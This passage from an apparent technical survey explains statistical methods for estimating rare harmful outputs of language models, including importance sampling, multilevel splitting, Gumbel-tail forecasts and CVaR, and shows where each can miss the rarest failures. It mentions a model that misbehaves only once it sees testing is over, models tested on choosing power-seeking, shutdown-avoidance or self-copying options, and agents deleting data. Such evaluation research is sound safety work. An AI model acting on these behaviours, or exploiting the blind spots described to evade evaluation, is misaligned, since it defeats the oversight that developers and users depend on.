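Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs rather than searching for inputs that produce the target. It records the activations, the numbers the model computes internally, just before the model chooses a token. It then estimates how often the activations would be extreme enough to produce the target. The main version splits each activation into two parts, its strength along one direction that matters for the target and the remainder, and pairs the strength from one input with the remainder from another. About 65,000 inputs give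 4.3 billion pairs, enough to include some one-in-a-billion events. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If θ is the true probability and θ̂ the estimate, the loss is

**θ/θ̂ − ln(θ/θ̂) − 1**

This loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 6.70 for one ten times too low and 1.40 for one ten times too high. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions.

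| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The top row is a proxy for direct sampling, which can't distinguish between these targets. Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had the advantage on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. But no method was precise. A method would have a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high.

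Wu and Hilton still consider activation extrapolation worth developing because importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that trigger the behaviour. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Similarly, if a model behaved badly only when it saw a particular sign that testing was over, a search might never find that sign.

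The paper's version of activation extrapolation is far from solving that problem. Many more samples improved its estimates only up to a point, and they remained worse than those from importance sampling, so its independence assumption was limiting its accuracy.

### How often one prompt draws a harmful response

Angell and colleagues work on the fixed-prompt problem. They tested 313 harmful requests by sampling 10,000 responses to each, which took more than 3 million responses per model, so they developed a way to estimate each request's elicitation probability with less compute.

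The evaluator adjusts the model's internal activations to make an altered version that misbehaves more often, then samples responses from it. Each harmful response gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Both models assign a probability to every token they could write, so the evaluator can calculate this ratio exactly. As with weights for risky inputs, the estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

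Suppose the original model responds harmfully to a prompt once in 10,000 tries and the altered model does so 20% of the time. In the ideal case, every harmful response has the same weight, 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 responses from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate is

100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001

The number of harmful responses varies by about √(500 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8.9 around its average of 100, so the relative error is about 9%. In 500 responses from the original model, the evaluator would expect only 0.05 harmful ones. Matching the 9% error would take about 1.25 million responses, or 2,500 times as many.

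The saving is much smaller in practice because the weights vary. Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They had similar success with prompts that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. Flattery was rarer, and the advantage over direct sampling was larger for it.

The check provides little evidence about the rarest failures. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response, 10,000 direct samples contain only one such response on average, so the reference value is itself rough. The comparison also leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful response, which are about 257 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model.

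The altered model must also stay close to the original. A stronger alteration produces harmful responses more often, but they are less like the ones the original would give, which makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues therefore choose the strength using a tenth of the requests. Altering the model requires access to its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), so outsiders can't use the method on a closed model.

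Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each request once, using the most likely next token at every step, each gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling, Llama at first gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen, but to more after about 1,000 tries per request. After 10,000 tries, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9%.

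Such a reversal can happen in a simple case. Suppose model C always responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and never to the others, while model D has a 1 in 1,000 chance of responding harmfully each time it is given any prompt. With one try per prompt, C fails on 1% of prompts and D on about 0.1%. With 10,000 tries per prompt, C still fails on 1%, but D fails at least once on practically all of them. If users send each prompt once, C does about ten times as much harm, assuming every failure is equally severe. But D is more dangerous if users can keep trying until they get the response they want.

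An estimate for one wording may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around any safeguards. The wording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If users used the 25 rewordings equally often, the average would be at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original. An evaluator therefore needs estimates for many wordings. These estimates can also help forecast the worst result among prompts nobody has tested.

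### Training the altered model

The activation method needs examples of the behaviour to build and tune the altered model, and these are hard to collect when the behaviour is extremely rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by training the altered model with a substitute signal. The training rewards the model for moving towards the event and penalises it for departing from the original model's behaviour. The penalty grows when the effective sample size indicates that the importance weights are too uneven.

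The substitute signal can be broader than the event itself. If the event is an AI agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the signal could reward any attempt to issue a delete command. Some of those attempts will fail for lack of permission, which wastes samples but does not bias the estimate. A signal that misses some of the ways the event can happen is worse, because the altered model may then almost never produce them.

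Yang and colleagues tested the method mainly on whether a response contains a particular token. They chose this harmless event because they could calculate its true probability accurately. At each position in an ordinary response, the model assigns some probability to the target token. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears gives an estimate that is right on average, even if the token never appears in the sample. This let them measure probabilities near one in a billion to within about 1%.

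The table shows how many responses each method needed to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of repeated trials. The model was GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters. The last column compares total compute, including the compute used to train the altered model.

| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Samples from the trained model | Cost of direct sampling / cost of the new method |
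|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 50 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| Three tokens in a set order within 10 | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three tokens in any order within 10 | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Three tokens in any order within 10 | 1 in 12,400 | 37,000 | 640 | 0.6 |
| Three tokens in a set order within 10 | 1 in 9,700 | 29,000 | 256 | 0.4 |

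The top row is an average over ten events. Training takes about the same amount of compute however rare the event is, so it is worthwhile only when direct sampling would take a great deal. In the bottom two rows, the new method needed far fewer samples but used more compute overall. Events that could happen in any order were harder than those with a set order, because the altered model had to produce every order.

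The 949-fold saving isn't comparable with the 10- to 20-fold saving for harmful responses, because the events here are much rarer and easier to define, and Yang and colleagues didn't run Angell and colleagues' activation method on them. They tested a limited version of their own method that adjusts activations instead of retraining the weights, and it was less accurate. This suggests that retraining helps, at least for events with a good substitute signal. The savings were generally smaller on the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 than on GPT-2 Small.

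### When the weights explode

The worked example assumed that every harmful response has the same weight. In general, with n responses from the altered model, the relative error is

**√((1 − r + V) / (r · n))**

where r is the share of the altered model's responses that are harmful and V measures how uneven their weights are (the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean). This is a rearrangement of a formula from Yang and colleagues. With r at 20% and n at 500, the error is 9% if V is zero and 33% if V is 10.

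Long responses tend to have more uneven weights, because a response's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differed by 10% at every token, always in the same direction, the weight would change by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, over 50 tokens. An agent can produce many thousands of tokens.

The evaluator may also fail to notice that the weights are uneven. Suppose the original model can give a harmful response as plain instructions or inside a story, each with a probability of 0.00005. The altered model gives plain instructions 20% of the time but writes the harmful story only once in a million responses. Plain instructions then have a weight of 0.00005/0.2 = 0.00025, and a harmful story has a weight of 0.00005/0.000001 = 50.

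In 99.95% of tests with 500 responses, no story appears, so the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true probability, with an apparent error of only 9%. In the remaining tests, a single story adds 50/500 = 0.1 to the estimate, making it about 1,000 times too high. As with harmful messages that a classifier misses, almost every test gives an estimate that is too low but looks precise, and the effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem.

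The same problem can make a search over inputs return an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling often did this for the rarest targets because it never found an input that produced them. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the probability when direct sampling returns zero, but a zero from importance sampling gives no such limit because the search may have covered the wrong inputs.

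False flags are also a problem with importance sampling. In the worked example, about 400 of the altered model's 500 responses are harmless, and these have an average weight of about 1.25. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, there is a 33% chance of at least one false flag. Each false flag would typically add 1.25/500 = 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true probability. But the grader would flag only about 100 responses, so people could check them all, starting with those that have the largest weights.

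### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

Multilevel splitting avoids looking for the rare event all at once. It requires a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure. If L₁, L₂ and so on up to L_K are increasing levels of the score, and failure means reaching L_K, then

**P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K, given score ≥ L_{K−1})**

Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample, even if the product is tiny. The procedure has four steps:

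1. Draw a few thousand cases at random and score them.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed share of the cases, such as 40%, reaches it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the surviving cases until the sample is back to its original size. Then change each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches the point of failure, and multiply the shares together.

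If 40% of the cases survive at each of 20 levels, the estimated probability is 0.4²⁰, or about 1 in 90 million. With 2,000 cases per level and independent samples, the relative error would be about 12%. Direct sampling would need more than 6 billion cases to reach the same relative error.

The random changes in step 3 must preserve the original distribution among cases above the level. Otherwise the factors are not the right conditional probabilities, and their product is not the probability of failure. An evaluator who simply let another model rewrite prompts to be more dangerous would be running an adversarial search, which can find failures but doesn't measure how often they occur.

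Engineers use subset simulation, a method closely related to splitting, to estimate the chance that a structure will fail. In 2019, Stefan Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers by making small random changes to the images. Text is harder to change gradually because replacing one word can change the whole meaning.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) avoid this difficulty by changing the model's activations instead of its input text. They tested their method on the same small models and random inputs as Wu and Hilton. The score is the margin by which the model rates the target token above every other token, and the event occurs when this margin reaches zero. To keep the changes realistic, they first fit a probability distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs. They then use 2,000 sets of activations,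 keep the top 40% at each level and try 900 random changes to each set before moving to the next level.

Splitting produced estimates centered closer to the true values than those from activation extrapolation, which were usually too high, but its individual errors varied more. It was also 300 to 400 times slower. For the two-layer model, splitting took 408 seconds per target, compared with 1.3 seconds for extrapolation.

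The results depend on how well the fitted distribution describes extreme activations. Parulekar and Liu tried different fitted distributions on 12 targets in each of three input distributions and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. On the hexadecimal inputs, the share was zero with the setting that allowed most for extreme values, 8% with their standard setting and 92% with a normal distribution. A normal distribution makes very large values extremely unlikely, so it leaves out most of the activations that would produce the target. The choice mattered much less for the other two input distributions.

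The sampling checks didn't reveal the problem, because the share of random changes that the method accepted looked normal even in runs that badly underestimated the probability. Those checks show whether the method is exploring the fitted distribution properly, not whether that distribution is right. The method may also explore some activations that no input text would produce.

Splitting can in principle work on a closed model, since it needs only a way to vary the inputs and a score for the responses. Suppose a grader scores how harmful responses are, and 10% of prompts reach the first level of harm. Of those, 10% reach the second level. Of the prompts that reach the second level, 5% reach the third, and 2% of those produce a fully harmful response. The estimated probability of a fully harmful response is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 100,000.

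This saves effort only if partly harmful responses lead towards fully harmful ones. If a model either refuses completely or complies completely, there are no useful levels in between. The same problem arises with many agent failures. For example, an agent either deletes the database or doesn't, and it is hard to score how close it came.

Other methods that rely on gradual changes to text can also get stuck. Jake Dorman and colleagues developed one that edits a model's responses step by step, guided by a score. Yang and colleagues tested it on single-token events, giving it 1.38 times the computing budget of their own method. It was accurate for moderately common events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

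### Scoring estimates when underestimates cost more

Comparing these methods requires a way to score their errors. A developer that underestimates the probability of a catastrophic failure may release a dangerous model, while one that overestimates it may waste money on safeguards or delay a safe release. Many developers would consider the underestimate worse.

Relative squared error, a common score, penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. It is (θ̂/θ − 1)², where θ̂ is the estimate and θ is the true probability, so a method that always returns zero scores 1 and beats a method that is always three times too high, which scores 4. Yang and colleagues instead measure error as the number of factors of ten between the estimate and the truth, which makes the error infinite for an estimate of zero. They report the error that 95% of trials stay within.

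The Itakura–Saito loss penalises underestimates more, but it too is infinite when the estimate is zero. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates to fit the known probabilities, which turned the zeros into small positive numbers. An evaluator can't do that in practice, because the method is meant to find the true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses with an adjustable penalty:

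**loss = θ^(α−2) × ∫ (t − θ) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = θ to t = θ̂**

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes a tenfold error cost nearly the same whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The number α sets the balance between underestimates and overestimates. With ε close to zero, tenfold errors cost:

| α | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Ratio |
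|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.41 | 100 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for a neutral comparison of methods and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

The choice can decide which method wins. These are the average losses on the four-layer model, without any adjustment to the estimates:

| Method | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
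| Splitting | 28 | 4,547 |
| Activation extrapolation | 47 | 857 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 380 | 279,000 |
| Importance sampling, each token separately | 707 | 538,000 |

Splitting does best when overestimates and underestimates count equally, but extrapolation does best when underestimates count more, because its estimates are usually too high. Splitting's lead also weakened when Parulekar and Liu removed the targets whose true probabilities were least certain, and splitting no longer consistently beat extrapolation at α = 1.5.

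Importance sampling comes last here, although it came first in Wu and Hilton's comparison. The main reason is probably that its zero estimates now carry very large penalties. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the extrapolation code, which improved that method's results.

Under the Itakura–Saito loss, the best single estimate is the mean of the probabilities the evaluator considers possible. If the true probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million, the best estimate is about 1 in 20,000, which is close to the higher value. This estimate already reflects the loss's heavier penalty for underestimates, so the evaluator doesn't need to inflate it. An evaluator who wants an extra safety margin can report an upper limit alongside the estimate.

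### Artificial inputs and missing ground truth

The input-distribution methods have been tried only on artificial text. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, so even their English inputs are strings of unrelated words. Their importance sampling relies on this independence because it needs the exact probability of every input. The behaviour they test for is also a single token, which a developer could block, whereas a harmful plan may take thousands.

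To make the inputs more like real use, Wu and Hilton suggest generating them with another language model. Importance weighting would still be possible because that model's probabilities are known. But the estimate would describe that model's prompts, so any difference between them and what users send would affect the risk estimate. Even a correct estimate becomes outdated once attackers discover an input that triggers the failure.

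Checking the estimates is just as difficult. At a probability of one in a billion, Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs contain only about four hits, so the reference value has a relative error of 48%. Yang and colleagues have more accurate references because they can read the probability of a token directly from the model. This isn't possible when a grader has to judge whether a whole response is harmful. For such behaviour, Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only down to probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

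An evaluator could test a method on failures common enough to measure by direct sampling, then apply it to rarer ones. Parulekar and Liu chose their settings this way, using targets with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. In their later check, those settings still produced an estimate at least 1,000 times too low for one of the 12 rarer hexadecimal targets.

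## Forecasting the worst cases of a large deployment from a small test

A test can show how close a model came to failing even if every response was harmless. The highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to rise as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to include a prompt that is unusually likely to cause a failure. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method that extrapolates this rise to deployments hundreds of times larger than the test. Unlike importance sampling, it doesn't require the evaluator to make failures more common.

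### Extending a line through the riskiest prompts

1. The evaluator draws m prompts at random from the kind that users will send and estimates each one's elicitation probability p, for example by sampling many responses.
2. The evaluator converts each p to an elicitation score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
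3. The evaluator takes the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, and about one in 100 as high as the tenth.
4. The evaluator fits a straight line relating the ten scores to the logarithms of these frequencies.
5. The evaluator extends the line to a frequency of one in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment, and converts the resulting score back to a probability.

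Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The fitted line is ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. In terms of p, this is

**−ln p = C · n^(1/a)**

where C is the constant e^(b/a). Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln p by the same factor, which is less than one.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001 and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.01. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, and the forecast assumes that it keeps falling by a third:

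| Frequency of the prompt | −ln p | p | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | From the test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | From the test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | Forecast |

Within the test, p rises tenfold from one row to the next. At that rate, it would reach 1 at one prompt in 100,000. The score prevents this by making p rise more slowly as it approaches 1.

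### Why the highest scores might follow a line

Extreme-value theory is the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Its best-known result resembles the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values usually follows a bell curve. If the highest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must belong to one of three families. The Fréchet family applies to power-law tails, the Weibull family to many quantities with a fixed upper limit, and the Gumbel family to many tails in between, including those of the normal and exponential distributions.

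For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the share of values above x is

S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is a small number, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost exactly ε for any small ε. So S(x) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β), and therefore

**ln S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β**

This is a straight line in x, which is why Jones and colleagues call their approach the Gumbel-tail method.

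The theorem doesn't show that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues argue that they do by analogy with training, in which a language model's loss falls roughly as a power of the computing used. Picking the best of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so −ln p might fall as a power of n. Even within the Gumbel family, a straight line may only be an approximation. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the tails of normal and log-normal distributions are curved on this plot (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026). The case for the method therefore rests mainly on how well its forecasts work.

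### Three forecasts from one line

Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment prompts. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 0.13.

Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The evaluator finds it by reading the line in the other direction, from the threshold to the share of prompts. In the example, the estimate for a threshold of 50% is one prompt in 47 million.

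Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model responds once to each of the n prompts. Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulating a deployment, drawing most of the failure probabilities from the test results and the highest ones from the line. In the example, the riskiest 1% of prompts alone would cause about 0.5 failures per 10,000 prompts. The aggregate risk is therefore at least 39% for 10,000 prompts and 99% for 100,000, even though the worst prompt among 100,000 probably fails only about one time in eight.

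Behaviour frequency matters most when people can share and reuse a prompt that works reliably, while aggregate risk matters most when a single harmful response is enough to cause serious damage.

In all three forecasts, n counts only prompts of the kind tested. If the test consists of attempts to obtain a dangerous recipe, and one message in 10,000 is such an attempt, 90,000 such prompts correspond to 900 million messages.

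### Accuracy on dangerous requests

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts. They removed prompts that already contained the key fact, then repeatedly divided the rest into small test sets and larger deployment sets. For worst-query risk, they used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each.

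Sampling enough responses to every prompt would have taken too much compute, so the researchers mostly used the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the key fact, or that it would supply that sentence's key word once the sentence had begun. They could calculate either probability exactly without sampling.

For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores in each test, which is the same as fitting a log-normal curve to −ln p. This gives ordinary prompts much more influence on the forecast. The table shows the average error in factors of ten, so an error of 2 means the forecast was 100 times too high or too low.

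| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-query risk, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average (measured on the log scale). The average error was smaller with larger tests, falling from 2.0 with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

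The Gumbel-tail method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. It tends to forecast too high, which is useful for safety, but part of this bias comes from the fitting procedure. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the highest test score is, on average, rarer than the method assumes, which makes the forecast rise too fast. Even if the true tail were perfectly straight, a forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test would, on average, match the highest score in a deployment about 4.6 times that size.

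A smaller experiment came closer to measuring harmful responses. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word. Forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 on a log scale, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in deployment would be the same as in the test gave an error of 0.47. When no test prompt succeeded more than half the time but some deployment prompt did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The probabilities in this experiment were much higher than those in the main experiment, which leaves less room for large errors on a log scale.

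### Power-seeking and self-preservation

The researchers also tested the method on ordinary instructions rather than attacks. Companies that build on a language model usually give it a system prompt, which sets its role and tone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 of these, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each system prompt, the model being tested answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. In one question, it chose between analysing data for a government agency's existing policies and creating new policies for the agency. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model picked the misaligned option.

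Forecasts of the highest probability on a single question had an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. But some tests already contained a system prompt that made the misaligned option more likely than not, which left little to forecast. In the other tests, the average error was 0.19 for the forecasts and 0.28 for the log-normal fit.

For the share of system prompts that would push the model over 50%, the Gumbel-tail method had an error of 1.05 orders of magnitude and the log-normal fit had an error of 4.10. The first was typically off by a factor of about 11, and the second by more than 10,000. When the researchers combined the probabilities over ten questions at a time, the two methods had similar errors in worst-query risk. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do as an agent with real tools.

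### Forecasts for unseen prompts

Angell and colleagues replaced the single-sentence proxy with estimates of the probability of any harmful response. They used their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, putting a random 30% in a test set and treating the rest as the deployment. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

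**1 − F(τ)ⁿ**

For example, if 1% of test prompts have a probability above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that 100 new prompts will include at least one. The forecasts closely matched the results on the remaining prompts.

This is an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The formula doesn't extrapolate, so if no test prompt exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero however large the deployment. The deployment set was also only a little more than twice the size of the test set. Because each request had 25 rewordings, a random split would put at least one wording of almost every request in the test set. The result therefore shows that the forecasts work for new wordings, but not for new requests. Angell and colleagues suggest that the probability estimates could also be used as inputs to the Gumbel-tail method.

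Other research has found a similar pattern for repeated attacks, where the share of harmful requests with at least one successful attempt grows predictably with the number of attempts.

### When the top ten scores aren't in the tail

The ten highest scores are useful only if they already follow the pattern of the most extreme ones. In a test of 1,000 prompts they are the top 1%, but in a test of 100 they are the top 10%, which may include many ordinary prompts.

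Schwarzer and Niekum tried an even smaller test of 44 prompts, in which the top ten are almost a quarter of the sample. They used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested. At the deployment size where each model's error was largest, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

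A fixed safety margin wouldn't reliably correct such errors. In another experiment on offensive opening words, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast deployments ten times the size of the test. On average, the forecasts were too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the scores level off near an upper limit, which the line doesn't account for.

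An evaluator can check for curvature by using a tenth of the test set to forecast the highest score in the rest. But this check covers only frequencies high enough to measure in the test set. Jones and colleagues likewise checked their forecasts only on deployments they could simulate. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would extend the line over six factors of ten, about three times as far as their forecasts from 1,000 prompts to 90,000.

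### When deployment prompts differ from test prompts

The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one collection. In a real deployment, attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it as it improves, so the distribution can shift after the test.

A test can closely resemble the deployment on average and still differ from it in the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference but have very different one-in-n scores. They also built a game in which prompts are designed to make a model reveal a password. When they drew the test only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment from the other types, the squared forecast error rose 4.5-fold.

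Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found that the choice of prompts matters for other methods too. They used subset simulation to estimate how often artificial prompts make a model write extremely long or repetitive responses. The estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently, so they use the results to compare models on the same prompts, not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

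### A cluster of worse prompts beyond the sample

Even if both sets come from the same distribution, a small test may contain none of the prompts that matter most. Suppose most prompts follow the line in the worked example, but one in 20,000 uses an unusual code that the model's safety training didn't cover. Suppose also that the model responds harmfully to these prompts 90% of the time.

A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing no coded prompts. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, so the forecasts are the same as before. But a deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain five coded prompts on average and almost certainly at least one.

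| | Forecast | With the coded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk for 100,000 prompts | 0.13 | 0.9 |
| Share of prompts that fail more than half the time | 1 in 47 million | About 1 in 20,000 |

The forecast frequency of the behaviour is too low by a factor of more than 2,000. The test results wouldn't reveal this error, because the ten points could lie exactly on a line. Fitting a different curve wouldn't help, since the scores of ordinary prompts contain no information about the coded ones. By the rule of three, the evaluator would need about 60,000 test prompts for a 95% chance of including a coded prompt.

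Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and trained the model to reduce the difference between the forecast and the actual worst cases. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the model far less likely to reveal the password. But the training set has to be large enough to include the rare kind of prompt, so this approach can't protect against kinds that nobody has collected.

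### Probability without severity

All three forecasts estimate how likely a behaviour is, not how much harm it does. In the worked example, the riskiest 1% of prompts cause about five failures per 100,000 prompts, whether each failure is a rude word or usable instructions for a nerve agent. The prompt with the highest elicitation probability also may not be the most dangerous. For example, a model might give a vague, mostly useless answer to one prompt half the time, and give complete instructions to another once in 10,000 tries.

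To estimate expected harm, an evaluator could make a separate forecast for each level of severity. The most severe level would probably be the hardest to forecast. The method needs ten prompts with measurable probabilities. Even for their broad category of useful instructions, Jones and colleagues sometimes had to increase the number of responses per prompt from 100 to 500 because too few prompts had produced any useful instructions.

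## Statistics that describe the tail of harm

A model that does a little harm in every conversation can have the same expected harm as one that is almost always harmless but occasionally disastrous. An evaluator needs a statistic besides the mean to tell them apart.

### Conditional value at risk

The usual choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean harm among the worst given share of cases. For n cases and a share t, the evaluator sorts the cases by harm and averages the worst t·n of them:

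**CVaR = (sum of the t·n largest harms) / (t·n)**

Suppose two models each handle ten cases:

| | Harm in each case | Mean | CVaR, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Model F | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6, 40 | 5 | 23 |

For model F, the worst fifth is the last two cases, so its CVaR is (6 + 40)/2 = 23. A simpler statistic, value at risk, is the harm at which the worst fifth begins. It is 7 for E and 6 for F, which makes F look slightly safer. F's value at risk would still be 6 if its worst case did 4,000 units of harm instead of 40. Papers usually label CVaR by the share of cases it leaves out, so CVaR₉₅ covers the worst 5%.

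CVaR adds no information beyond the mean when failures are rarer than the chosen share of worst cases. If a model does harm in only 1% of cases, its worst 5% contains all of that harm plus some harmless cases, so its CVaR is 20 times its mean. Any two such models would rank the same way on both statistics, including models A and B from the earlier example, which fail on about 2% and 1% of inputs.

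The evaluator can choose a share smaller than the failure rate, or average over failures alone. But if a developer fixes only mild failures, the average over failures rises even though the model does less harm.

### Rankings by the mean and by the tail

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. They compared 12 models on about 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic measures into one quality score per response. Their ranking favours a model if its average score is higher across its worst 1% of responses, its worst 2% and so on up to 100%. Flan-T5 came last in this ranking but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic.

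Mean win rate measures how often a model beats the others, not its average score, so a model can do well by winning narrowly most of the time and losing badly the rest. Flan-T5 also came 11th when Nitsure and colleagues compared whole distributions without extra emphasis on the tail. The result is therefore a strong argument against ranking models by win rate, but weaker evidence that mean scores and tail statistics rank them differently.

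A direct comparison of means and tails shows much less disagreement. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three language models, two of which were also among the 11, scored the responses for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. The rankings by CVaR₉₅ and by mean are the same except that two adjacent models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, swap places. The abstract reports more than twofold differences in tail exposure between models with similar averages, but in the main results, models whose means are within 10% of each other have CVaRs within 14% of each other.

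The tail makes up a larger share of the total score for some models than for others. The worst 5% of prompts account for about 53% of the total for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 19% for Llama 3.1 405B, which had the highest mean. That 5% is only about 45 prompts. Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into tiers because many of the confidence intervals overlap.

### Guarantees on tail risk

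Instead of only measuring CVaR, a developer can try to keep it below a limit. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, do this without retraining the model:

1. The model writes several responses to each prompt in a calibration set. People rate the harm in each response, and an automatic scorer rates it too.
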